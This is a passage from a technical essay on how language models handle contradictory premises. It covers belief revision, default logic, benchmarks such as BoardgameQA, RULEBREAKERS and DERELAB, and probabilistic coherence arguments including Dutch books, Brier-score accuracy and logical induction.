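The difference matters even more when the beliefs are already inconsistent. Because of explosion, the valve report and a contradictory story about Juliet have the same closure, though their original lists differ, and no procedure could recover the report's four premises from that closure. Removing enough items from an inconsistent list to make it consistent is called consolidation, and Roos's procedure is one way of doing it. A developer who wants a model to repair contradictions therefore has to preserve the original sentences and accept that Abe and Bob will get different labels.

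### Contradictory rules with stated preferences

*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark for resolving contradictions by ranking rules. Each item describes a board game with some facts, some rules, a ranking of some of the rules, and a question. In one example, the frog has $81, the lion $48 and the dog $3. Under Rule 1, if the frog has more money than the other two combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields. Under Rule 2, which outranks Rule 1, anything that attacks those fields does not build a power plant near them. Nothing in the item shows that the frog attacks the fields, so Rule 2 doesn't apply, and the frog builds the plant.

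A program creates each item backwards. It picks a conclusion, chooses a rule that would produce it, and then either adds the facts the rule needs or repeats the process to derive them. At each step it may add a conflicting rule, which produces one of two kinds of conflict:

- In a Type 1 conflict, the rule that gives the right answer has the higher rank, so a model can ignore the other rule.
- In a Type 2 conflict, the rule that gives the right answer has the lower rank. As in the frog example, a model has to establish that the conditions of the higher-ranked rule can't be proved.

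The labels are "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", in equal numbers. The researchers made sure that the preferences settle every conflict, so there is no label for an unresolved one. They also require the starting facts to be consistent and rank them above anything a rule implies. That ranking would decide the valve report without any stated preference. A, ¬B and C are facts, so A is "proved", B is "disproved", and the manual's rule loses. The format cannot express greater trust in the rule than in the valve indicator.

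The models that Kazemi and colleagues trained on the task in 2023 handled one step of reasoning but did much worse with two or three, whereas earlier researchers had found nearly perfect scores on longer problems without conflicts. Models that saw only a few examples in the prompt did poorly at every length. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of conflicts rose, and Type 2 conflicts were slightly harder. Models often reached the right label through an invalid proof.

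*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, includes a harder version with 200 questions that take six to eight steps. Guessing would score 33.3%, and a third of the right answers are "unknown".

| Model | Accuracy | Share of answers that were "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.5% | 73.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | 53.0% | 65.5% |
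| DeepSeek R1 | 75.5% | 39.7% |

The researchers infer that the models answered "unknown" because they failed to find proofs that existed. The 2023 models that had learned to write proofs tended to make the opposite error. One recognised 268 of about 333 "unknown" items at one step but only 2 at two steps, because it wrote a proof whether or not one existed. These two failures need different remedies. On a test that rewards abstaining, the later models' failure to find proofs could also be mistaken for care about contradictions.

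Newer models probably fail to find proofs far less often, since they score almost perfectly on Zheng and colleagues' problems. But those problems had no conflicting rules, so the scores don't measure how well current models apply a stated preference.

### How well models revise and retract

When the beliefs a developer wants to revise are in a model's parameters, the developer can try model editing, which changes those parameters so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, such as the title of a singer's latest album. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is belief revision and has the same unsolved problems, of which they list twelve. Some concern what the right result would be. For example, if a model learned that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, it isn't clear which country it should assign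 them to. Other problems concern the edit request, which normally comes without a source or evidence, and whether a model has beliefs to edit at all.

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 204 million tokens of artificial text about 100,000 facts, some of which made others likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. A separate statistical model, fitted to the same text and the requested edit, calculated what a rational reasoner would believe after the edit. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the language model gave the requested new answer every time but the right related answer only 1% of the time. For example, it would state a person's new university but keep the occupation that went with the old one.

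The researchers tested only one editing method on a model with just 83 million parameters, so larger models might do better. But they also suggest that the failure could have a cause unrelated to size. Training a model to predict text that never changes gives it no practice in revising beliefs, so a few more steps of the same training may not lead it to revise any.

Information in a prompt is easier to change, but models have trouble there too. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model chooses the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answers, the user withdraws the statement that a candidate has priority. Sometimes that candidate also has the highest score,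 so the answer should stay the same.

All the models answered correctly at first. After the user withdrew a premise, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Writing a short explanation first raised accuracy in the latter case to 74.5%. In AGM's terms, the withdrawal was a contraction, which removes a premise without asserting its negation. The models often treated the conclusion as withdrawn too, even though it had other support.

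Telling the models to check the remaining evidence added an average of only 3.2 percentage points across four datasets in the cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on the same kind of problem added 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the dataset. But fine-tuning on the candidate task alone added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three, so much of the improvement probably came from learning patterns specific to each task.

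*DeltaLogic* (2026), which makes small edits to the premises of reasoning problems, reports a wider range of errors in small models. Some kept their old answers, some switched to uncertain answers, and others mostly revised correctly but occasionally changed an answer that was still correct. A test in which every edit changes the answer would miss the failure that Park and colleagues found and would reward a model for changing its answer whenever a user objects.

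### Where the ranking comes from

Ranked premises, entrenchment and BoardgameQA all depend on an ordering that logic doesn't supply. BoardgameQA includes the ordering in the prompt, but in ordinary use nobody states one, and something else determines which claim the model accepts.

Many systems get their documents by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that standard versions choose passages by similarity to the question and ignore credibility. It proposes multiplying each similarity score by a reliability score for the type of source. This makes the ranking explicit, but somebody still has to choose the reliability scores, and the paper tests the method only where a label on each document reveals which ones are unreliable. The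 scores also couldn't distinguish between two instruments in the same plant, which would have the same source type. A developer can also restrict the search to approved documents, but *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that a curated collection can't answer every question.

Another option is to ask the model to judge its sources. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle conflicting evidence and by default treats all documents equally. In a preliminary experiment, a model first assessed the trustworthiness of the documents and then rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score barely changed, rising from 85.03 to 85.19, though the experiment covered only one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, and one benchmark. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models often rely on poor signs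 of trustworthiness in retrieved documents, but sometimes learn more from the more informative sources during fine-tuning.

Without a deliberate ranking, a program may favor the most recent statement. AGM's second postulate requires the revised beliefs to include the new statement. A program that read the valve report one sentence at a time and revised its beliefs after each would keep ¬B, which comes after A and the rule. If the inspector had listed the valve reading last, the program would keep A, so its conclusion about whether the valve is open would depend on the order of the sentences.

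Preferring newer information is sensible when the world has changed. The Encyclopedia distinguishes revision, in which a reasoner learns more about the same situation, from updating, in which the situation itself has changed. If one report describes a valve as open at 9:00 and another as shut at 10:00, they may both be right, and the later one better indicates the valve's current position. If both describe the valve at 9:00, the second report's later date is no reason to prefer it. Labeling each statement with the time it describes lets a program tell these cases apart and prefer newer information only in the first.

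Repetition can also create a ranking. One of the relations Batens discusses uses only the maximal consistent subsets with the most premises. In the valve report, all three have three premises, so they tie. If the inspector adds a summary line, "the valve is open and the pump is on", the two subsets that contain A grow to four premises and the third stays at three. The program then concludes that the valve is open, even though the inspector has provided no new evidence. A user who keeps telling a chatbot that it is wrong does something similar, and a model that treats each message as a fresh input under AGM's second postulate has to accept the user's claim the first time.

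Developers want models to defer somewhat to users, who often correct real mistakes. Hase and colleagues note that tests of model editing don't separate cases where a model should accept a change from cases where it should resist one. Theories of non-prioritised revision let a reasoner accept some new statements and reject others. In semi-revision, the reasoner adds the new statement and then restores consistency by removing the least valuable items, which may include the new statement. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner rejects any input that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs. Both would allow a model to refuse an unsupported claim that the gauge is wrong, but someone has to decide how much value to give the claim or which beliefs to protect.

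If the developer has a record of each source's past errors, they can use it to rank the sources, put the ranking in the prompt, and reward the answer that follows from it. The record has to concern the kind of fact in question, since a gauge's accuracy on tank levels is no reason to trust it more about pipes. Without such a record, the inevitable consequences are a safer basis for labels. In both cases, the answer should mention the premise it sets aside. If the program trusts a gauge that has failed and answers only "the valve is shut", it will mislead the operator. The answer "the valve is probably shut, although its indicator shows it open" gives the operator a reason to check the valve.

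## Handling exceptions and unstated background knowledge

The valve report may not need repairing. The manual's sentence, "if the valve is open, the tank drains", probably means that the tank normally drains when the valve is open, and a blocked pipe doesn't make that false. On this reading, all four premises can be true. The valve is open, the tank isn't draining, and something unusual has happened.

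Many apparent contradictions in ordinary text arise because a generalisation has exceptions. An encyclopedia can state that birds fly and that penguins are birds that don't fly, and readers don't consider it inconsistent. Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics, which are generalisations about a kind that tolerate exceptions and contain no word such as "all" or "most". Translating "birds fly" as "for everything, if it is a bird, it flies" creates a contradiction as soon as the text mentions a particular penguin. Translating generics with "most" isn't reliable either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are, while a generic about pit bulls attacking children can be true when very few of them do.

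### Reiter's default rules

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for reasoning with such generalisations. A default rule in this logic has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. The rule for birds is: if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, conclude that x flies. A program applies a set of defaults as follows:

1. Start with the facts and everything that classically follows from them.
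2. Find a default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justification doesn't contradict the set. Add its conclusion and whatever follows.
3. Repeat until no default adds anything.
4. Check that the finished set is still consistent with the justification of every default used, and discard the set if it isn't.

A set that passes is called an extension. If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, the single extension contains "Tweety flies". If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the default no longer applies and the conclusion disappears, even though the original premise remains.

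Defaults can conflict. In the standard example, the Nixon diamond, Quakers are by default pacifists, Republicans by default are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Whichever default the program applies first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. A credulous reasoner accepts anything in at least one extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in every extension and so draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. Credulous and sceptical reasoning resemble Rescher and Manor's weak and inevitable consequences, respectively.

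The same problem arises if "penguins don't fly" is itself a default. Reiter's procedure then produces two extensions for Tweety, but nearly everyone thinks the penguin rule should take priority because it is more specific. Researchers call this the penguin principle. A programmer can add it by ranking the defaults, or by changing the justification of the bird rule to "x flies and is not a penguin". The second remedy requires listing the exceptions, which for birds include ostriches, kiwis and any bird with a broken wing.

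The answers for the valve report depend on which parts of it the operator enters as defaults. An instrument reading can be a default too: if the indicator reads "open", the valve is normally open. A sceptical reasoner would then reach these conclusions:

| Instrument readings | Manual's rule | Is the valve open? | Is the tank draining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Strict | Yes and no (explosion) | Yes and no (explosion) |
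| Facts | Default | Yes | No |
| Defaults | Strict | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Defaults | Default | Yes | Unsettled |

The top row shows that default logic keeps explosion when the facts themselves conflict, so it does not protect against two contradictory sensor readings entered as facts. The next row gives the same answers as BoardgameQA's ranking of facts over rules, but here nothing is wrong with the report. This is convenient but risky, because a model that can always assume an exception will never flag a gauge as possibly broken. In the bottom row, the default runs only forwards, from an open valve to a draining tank, so the gauge never counts as evidence against the valve indicator, although most engineers would say it should.

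A program can compute labels of this kind. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) have a language model translate problems into answer set programming, a rule language in which "not" can mean that the program has no way to derive something. The bird rule becomes "x flies if x is a bird and nothing shows that x is abnormal". On non-monotonic tasks, this approach did much better than translating for classical solvers. Ishay and Lee attribute the gain to how easily the language expresses default rules and exceptions. *ABD* (2026) tests eleven frontier models on the reverse task, in which they are given observations that break a default and must propose a rule for which things are exceptions. A solver checks the proposals. The stronger models soon produce valid rules nearly every time, so the benchmark also measures how compact the rules are. Compactness matters because a rule that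 made everything an exception would remove every conflict.

### Properties of a good default logic

Default logics differ, so logicians have asked what properties all reasonable ones should share. In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor proposed a list that many researchers now use as a minimum. Let "P gives Q" mean that someone who knows only P should conclude Q by default.

- Reflexivity: P gives P.
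- Left logical equivalence: logically equivalent premises give the same conclusions.
- Right weakening: if P gives Q, then P gives everything that Q classically entails.
- Cut: if P gives Q, and P and Q together give R, then P alone gives R.
- Cautious monotony: if P gives Q and P gives R, then P and Q together give R.
- Or: if P gives R and Q gives R, then "P or Q" gives R.

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Cautious monotony guarantees this only when the added premise was already a conclusion. Together with cut, it ensures that adding an intermediate conclusion to the premises doesn't change what else follows from them. This matters for language models because they write out intermediate steps and then use them as premises.

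The penguin principle also follows from cautious monotony. If we know that something is a penguin, we can infer by default that it doesn't fly and that it is a bird. Cautious monotony then lets us add "it is a bird" to what we know and still infer that it doesn't fly. The argument still holds when the link between the two classes has exceptions, as in "college students are adults".

Reiter's logic lacks some of these properties. Suppose valve faults normally trigger the alarm, pump faults normally trigger it too, and there is a fault in the valve or the pump. By the "or" property, the alarm should be sounding. This doesn't follow in Reiter's logic, because we don't know which part is faulty and so can't establish the prerequisite of either default.

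The six properties are too weak for us to infer "white birds fly" from "birds fly", so any irrelevant detail could block a conclusion. Lehmann and Magidor later added rational monotony: if P gives R, and P doesn't give "not Q", then P and Q together give R. Nothing about birds suggests that they aren't white, so white birds fly.

In another respect, the properties may be too strong, because they imply that default conclusions combine. If P gives Q and P gives R, then P also gives "Q and R". An author who concludes by default that each of the 100 claims in a book is true would then have to conclude that the book contains no errors, which is the preface problem again.

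### Accepting an inference without calling it proof

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of default inference from the research literature, including Tweety and the Nixon diamond. Each pattern had 20 ordinary examples and 20 matching ones with invented words, such as "zarpies live in the ocean". The models answered yes or no. On the 15 patterns that the researchers considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, while ten models scored below 60%.

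A good default reasoner also has to treat these conclusions as less than certain. For eight patterns, the researchers therefore asked whether the conclusion could be "defeasibly" inferred from a generic, whether it followed deductively from the generic, and whether it followed deductively when the generic began with "all". For the simplest pattern, the right answers are yes, no and yes. The models answered yes about 80%, 75% and 75% of the time, so the wording of the question had little effect on their answers.

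Kirkpatrick and Sterken report 59–87% accuracy on default inferences and 25–61% on denying that these inferences are deductively valid. Each end of a range is an average over all 28 models for one pattern, so strong models could have done much better. The ranges also cover different patterns, because only the first includes examples in which a premise states outright that Tweety doesn't fly and the right answer is to refuse the inference. The models scored 87% on refusing it and 90% on denying that it is deductively valid. The gap is still large for the other seven patterns, where the models accepted the default inference 59–80.5% of the time and correctly denied deductive validity 25–61% of the time.

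Some of the "all" questions have contradictory premises. If all birds fly, Tweety is a bird and Tweety doesn't fly, does it follow that Tweety flies? The correct answer in the key is yes, as in classical logic, but the models answered yes only 7% of the time. The premises have the same form as the three conflicting ones in the valve report, for which Islam and colleagues would count "Indeterminate" as correct. A model trained on one of these benchmarks would therefore learn to give answers that are marked wrong on part of the other.

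Whether a default inference is labelled correct depends on the choice of logic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count it as correct to infer from "adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have one" that Mary isn't an adult. Reiter's rules don't allow that step because a default can't be applied in reverse, and the inference doesn't follow from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's properties either.

The study's most surprising result was that asking models to reason step by step before answering lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14 percentage points among the 18 models that scored above 75% when answering immediately. In some of its explanations, Gemini 1.5 Flash treated one hummingbird that doesn't drink nectar as a counterexample to the generic claim that hummingbirds drink nectar, or rejected an inference because it might turn out to be false, even though any default inference might.

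This average is weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning is generally harmful. Three older models (Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2) lost between 33 and 42 points, and without them the mean drop is 5.6 points. Four of the 18 models improved, including both versions of GPT-4o. Selecting models for their high scores also makes a decline more likely, since some of those scores will have been high by chance. The ten models that scored below 75% gained about 9 points on average.

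All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested newer models, again with invented words, in conversations that reveal one fact at a time. After each fact, the model judges whether a conclusion still holds. The researchers compared accuracy on facts that supported a model's current "yes" with accuracy on facts that defeated it. For Qwen3-32B on default rules, turning on its reasoning mode reduced the difference from 67 percentage points to 1.

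GPT-5.1, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning, changed its answer correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating updates. GPT-5-mini, which does use extended reasoning, correctly described 95.4% of such updates as weakening the conclusion but changed its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to resist evidence against what one already believes.

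Part of it could be a disagreement about labels. In everyday speech, evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so "weaker, but still yes" isn't absurd. The labelling program also marks a defeated conclusion "no", but in Reiter's logic, blocking a default only removes the reason for its conclusion, and the answer becomes "unknown" unless something supports the opposite. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish models that kept answering "yes" from any that switched to "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues did not compare the labels with human answers, which they list as a limitation. *ArgGYM* (2026) notes that benchmarks and training rewards for this kind of reasoning are much less developed than those for mathematics, code and deduction.

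### Giving up the rule instead of the conclusion

When Tweety turns out to be a penguin, a default reasoner withdraws "Tweety flies" but keeps the generic statement "birds fly". In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested whether seven open-weight models would also keep such generics. They typically asked a model whether birds fly, supplied the answer "yes", stated that penguins don't fly, and repeated the question. Agreement with the generics fell significantly for every model. On a set of abstract generics, such as "birds have property P", it fell to zero for four models.

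The published paper interprets this result in two incompatible ways. According to the introduction, a classical reasoner would reject "birds fly" on learning about penguins, and the results section notes that people keep believing it. By that account, the models behaved like classical reasoners who had read "birds" as "all birds". But the abstract and conclusion describe the same drop as matching non-monotonic reasoning. The introduction's account is better because, although the models withdrew an answer after receiving new information, which is non-monotonic in a minimal sense, they withdrew the wrong statement.

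Even that account may overstate how logically the models reason. Agreement also fell when the added statement supported the generic ("owls fly") or was irrelevant to it ("hoes can cut grass"). On the abstract generics, Mixtral's agreement dropped below 10% after a supporting example. For these items, the researchers had written the model's first "yes" themselves, and nobody can know whether birds have property P, so a model that then answers "no" hasn't clearly abandoned a belief. The everyday generics are more informative because the researchers kept only those that the model had accepted when asked separately. Irrelevant statements still pushed agreement below 50% for four models. Instability explains much of this behaviour, but it would have looked like a style of reasoning if the researchers had tested only exceptions.

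### Stockholm, Sweden and the missing premise

Generics leave their exceptions unstated. Other sentences leave out facts that the writer expects everyone to know, and a formal translation can go wrong by omitting them. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, built a test of 25,600 items around this problem. One example runs:

- Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden.
- Anne is not in Sweden.
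- So Anne is in Stockholm.

The argument is a disjunctive syllogism with an absurd conclusion. Chan and colleagues call such an item a rulebreaker and count "no" as the right answer to whether the conclusion follows. Half the items are rulebreakers, and each is paired with an ordinary item that names a different country, such as "Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany", for which the right answer is "yes". The test covers places, musical instruments, animals and sports. It also uses a second argument form, as in this rulebreaker: "If Anne is in Sweden, she is not in Stockholm. She is in Stockholm. So she is not in Sweden."

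The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which a model gets both items right. Guessing would score 25%, and always answering "yes" would score zero. The researchers first checked that the models knew the relevant facts, and removed 20 cities that at least one model had failed to place. The last column of the table shows the effect of a prompt that mentions common sense and introduces the second premise as a matter of fact.

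| Model | Pairs right | Rulebreakers right | Ordinary items right | Pairs right with the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.7% | 49.7% | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 56.3% | 91.0% | 40.1% |
| Phi-3 medium | 29.2% | 38.2% | 89.6% | 44.7% |
| Phi-3 mini | 20.8% | 21.1% | 99.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 31.9% |
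| Gemma 2 27B | 7.1% | 7.1% | 100.0% | 31.3% |

Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the models apply logical rules too rigidly, and present this as a warning about using formal logic to improve reasoning. The warning is fair for systems that translate sentences one at a time, but the example doesn't show that classical logic gives the wrong answer. Let P be "Anne is in Stockholm" and Q be "Anne is in Sweden". The stated premises are "P or Q" and "not Q", and P follows from them. Readers also know that P implies Q. With that premise added, both alternatives in "P or Q" put Anne in Sweden, which contradicts "not Q", so the premises are inconsistent. The premises of the second argument form become inconsistent in the same way once the geography is included.

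A program that checked the premises for consistency before labelling would therefore catch every such item, provided it had the fact about Stockholm. The fault lies in omitting a premise. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the premises conflict and that, in classical logic, any conclusion follows from them. When they ask models to write a conclusion, they count "nothing follows" as correct, which is a rule to abstain when premises contradict each other.

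Giving up disjunctive syllogism can't be the answer, because the ordinary items depend on it. The inference is invalid in LP, so the German argument would fail there along with the Swedish one. Priest's default version of LP handles both correctly once the geographical facts are included as premises, because it suspends the inference only where the information conflicts.

The wording of the questions also explains some, but not all, of the models' poor results. Some prompts asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, and a model that answered "yes" was correct given those premises. But Chan and colleagues found no consistent difference between "entail" and softer words such as "support", and GPT-4o got fewer than a third of the pairs right even when the prompt explicitly mentioned common sense. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

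A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on propositional logic scored 19.0% on pairs, compared with 60.7% for the original model. Fine-tuning slightly raised its score on ordinary items but lowered its score on rulebreakers from 65.7% to 20.7%. Training on labels that exclude background knowledge apparently taught the model to ignore that knowledge elsewhere.

Developers cannot add every known fact to every problem, and in some problems adding facts is a mistake. In Zheng and colleagues' item about multiples of 2, the model is meant to suppose a false premise, so the developer must not add facts of arithmetic. A sentence about where Anne is, however, is meant to describe the real world, so the developer should add facts of geography. Developers should state in each prompt whether the premises are suppositions or claims about the real world, and train the model on both kinds of problem.

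### When human judgement should set the label

The RULEBREAKERS labels rest on three psychological studies with 28, 80 and 41 participants. People given similar premises generally avoided conclusions that they recognised as contradicting the facts, and often answered that nothing followed. In one study, they were less likely to notice the contradiction when they didn't know the places. A typical participant might accept that Anne is in Funafuti and not in Tuvalu, but the benchmark would still mark that answer wrong because Funafuti is in Tuvalu. The benchmark sensibly bases its labels on what someone who knows every capital city would conclude, so they don't always match people's actual answers.

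Kirkpatrick and Sterken used expert judgements, and note that ordinary people sometimes disagree with the experts. Told that dogs are hairy and have four legs, and that Fido is a dog with three legs, the experts infer that Fido is hairy. Ordinary people often resist default conclusions about an individual known to break another rule. They may have a point, since whatever made Fido unusual in one way could have made him unusual in others. But people also make mistakes that developers wouldn't want a model to copy. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (2024) describes a documented human tendency to confuse generics, such as "dogs have four legs", with statements about "all", and finds signs of it in language models. Training on labels from untrained raters could therefore teach a model the confusion it was meant to remove.

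Human judgement should carry the most weight in deciding what a sentence means. Competent speakers can tell whether "birds fly" allows exceptions, and whether "in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden" means somewhere else in Sweden. Their judgement should carry much less weight in deciding what follows once the meaning is fixed, because a solver is more reliable at that and can show its steps. It therefore makes sense for people to mark each generalisation as strict or default and list the background facts that a reader should supply, and for a program to derive the label. If the raters disagree about a sentence, the developer can keep both readings and accept the answer that follows from either.

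The engineers who wrote the manual's rule about the valve can say whether they meant it to have exceptions. They may not know how often the tank fails to drain, and the plant's maintenance records are a better source for that.

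## Using probability as the consistency standard

Suppose the maintenance records show that the tank fails to drain one time in ten when the valve is open. Probability theory can use that number, whereas a default rule only marks the manual's sentence as having exceptions. Under probability theory, a reasoner also decides how strongly to believe each statement instead of which statements to accept.

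A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability:

- No statement has a credence below 0.
- Every logical truth has a credence of 1.
- If two statements can't both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of their credences.

If credences follow the laws of probability, the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, and a statement never has a higher credence than anything it entails.

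For the valve and the tank there are four possible situations, and no more than two of the conflicting premises are true in any of them:

| Situation | A | A→B | ¬B | Number true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, tank draining | true | true | false | 2 |
| Valve open, tank not draining | true | false | true | 2 |
| Valve shut, tank not draining | false | true | true | 2 |
| Valve shut, tank draining | false | true | false | 1 |

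To have coherent credences is to divide a total weight of 1 among the four rows and give each premise a credence equal to the total weight of the rows where it is true. The credences in the three premises therefore add up to 2 minus the weight of the last row, so their average is at most two thirds, as the comparison with the preface paradox showed.

The probability standard allows useful answers. Suppose the operator initially thinks the valve is equally likely to be open or shut. An open valve drains the tank nine times in ten, and a shut one never does. The valve indicator is right 95% of the time and the gauge 98%, with independent errors. The chance that the valve is open, the tank isn't draining and both instruments read correctly is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.047. The same method gives about 0.009 for a draining tank with a faulty gauge and 0.025 for a shut valve with a faulty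 indicator. Dividing each figure by their total gives probabilities of 58%, 11% and 31%, respectively.

The operator should therefore believe to degree 0.69 that the valve is open and to degree 0.89 that the tank isn't draining. The credence in the manual's rule, read as "not A, or B", is 0.42. These three credences add up to 2, and the credence that all three premises are true is 0. The operator can act on the two likelier claims without accepting a contradiction or choosing a premise to delete. No conclusion about the alarm follows.

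The calculation treats the readings as evidence without assuming they are correct. If the operator instead asked how probable the alarm is given that the whole report is true, they would have to divide by the probability that it is true, which is zero. The result is undefined in probability theory, whereas in classical logic the contradictory report implies every statement.

The result also depends on the error rates. If the valve indicator is right only 80% of the time, the credence that the valve is open falls from 0.69 to 0.32, and both sets of credences are coherent.

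### The betting argument

The best-known argument for the axioms treats a credence as the price of a bet. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. The theorem states that credences in a finite set of events are coherent exactly when they allow no Dutch book, which is a combination of bets at those prices that makes someone a profit whatever happens.

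Suppose a model gives each of the three conflicting premises a credence of 0.9 and treats 90 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the premise is true. A trader sells the model one ticket on each premise for a total of $2.70. At most two of the premises are true, so the trader pays out at most $2.00 and keeps at least 70 cents.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a trader can guarantee for each dollar of tickets, which is about 23 cents here. They show that this profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the credences coherent, where an adjustment is measured by its largest change to any single credence. Here, the model would have to lower all three credences by 0.23, to two thirds. A standard optimisation program can find this number without knowing how the events turned out.

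Critics object that losing money is a practical problem that anyone can avoid by refusing to bet. A model that answers questions about valves isn't betting. Defenders reply that the bets only expose an existing fault, since the model's credences imply a price of $2.70 for a set of tickets that can pay at most $2.00. The reply is fairly convincing where people use a model's probabilities to make decisions. A manager who set repair budgets from the three credences would be planning for a situation that can't arise. The reply is less convincing as an account of what is wrong with the beliefs themselves.

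### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument that doesn't involve money. Hofweber and colleagues use it to extend their case for coherence norms from contradictory beliefs to credences. Joyce's argument starts from a measure of how far credences are from the truth, usually the Brier score. The Brier score counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the difference between each credence and that value, and adds up the squares, so lower scores are better.

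If exactly two of the three valve premises are true, credences of 0.9 in each score 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.83, while credences of two thirds score 0.67. In the one situation where only a single premise is true, the scores are 1.63 and 1.00. The coherent credences are therefore more accurate in every situation, and the operator can know this without knowing which instrument has failed. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every situation. Under the Brier score, no coherent set can be improved on in this way.

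The main objection is that the result depends on how we measure distance from the truth. If we add up the differences without squaring them, the credences of 0.9 have a total error of 1.1 when two premises are true, while those of two thirds have a total error of 1.33. No coherent set then beats the incoherent one in every situation. Defenders answer that unsquared differences are a bad measure because they reward exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely would expect the best score from announcing 100%, whereas under the Brier score they would expect it from announcing 70%. That is a good reason to prefer the Brier score in training, even if one rejects Joyce's philosophical conclusion.

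The argument also doesn't guarantee that becoming coherent will improve a reasoner's score. Some coherent set of credences is better than the incoherent one, but the reasoner could adopt a different coherent set that is worse. For example, someone who became certain of A and A→B, and certain that the gauge was wrong, would be coherent. If the gauge was right, their score would be 2, which is worse than the 0.83 for the incoherent credences.

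### Certainty about every logical truth

Both arguments lead to a demand that no real reasoner can meet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because arithmetic determines the digit, a coherent reasoner must give the claim a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, which is incoherent either way.

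Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about facts, such as a valve's position, but not about what known facts imply. Language models have to handle uncertainty about implications whenever they attempt a hard problem or check 300 pages of records for contradictions.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard for reasoners with limited computing power. They imagine a market that sets a price each day for a share in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and its price represents the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A slow deductive process publishes theorems as the market runs. Traders see the prices and place orders, but each trader's strategy must be computable in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

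A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed amount. Its shares are valued under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and, once the theorem appears, gain 50 cents every day. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This criterion relaxes de Finetti's condition by ignoring Dutch books that would take too long to find.

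Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this criterion and prove, among other results, that each price converges to a limit and that the limits are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the axioms refute. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove that it does so for every input. A logical inductor eventually assigns, for each new input, a probability near 1 to the output being one of the three, long before anyone could finish running the program. For distant digits of π that no efficient method can predict, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the digit being 7.

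These guarantees concern the long run and set no limit on how long the reasoner may take to meet them. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Any test of a language model consists of finitely many answers, so no test result could show that a model violates the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

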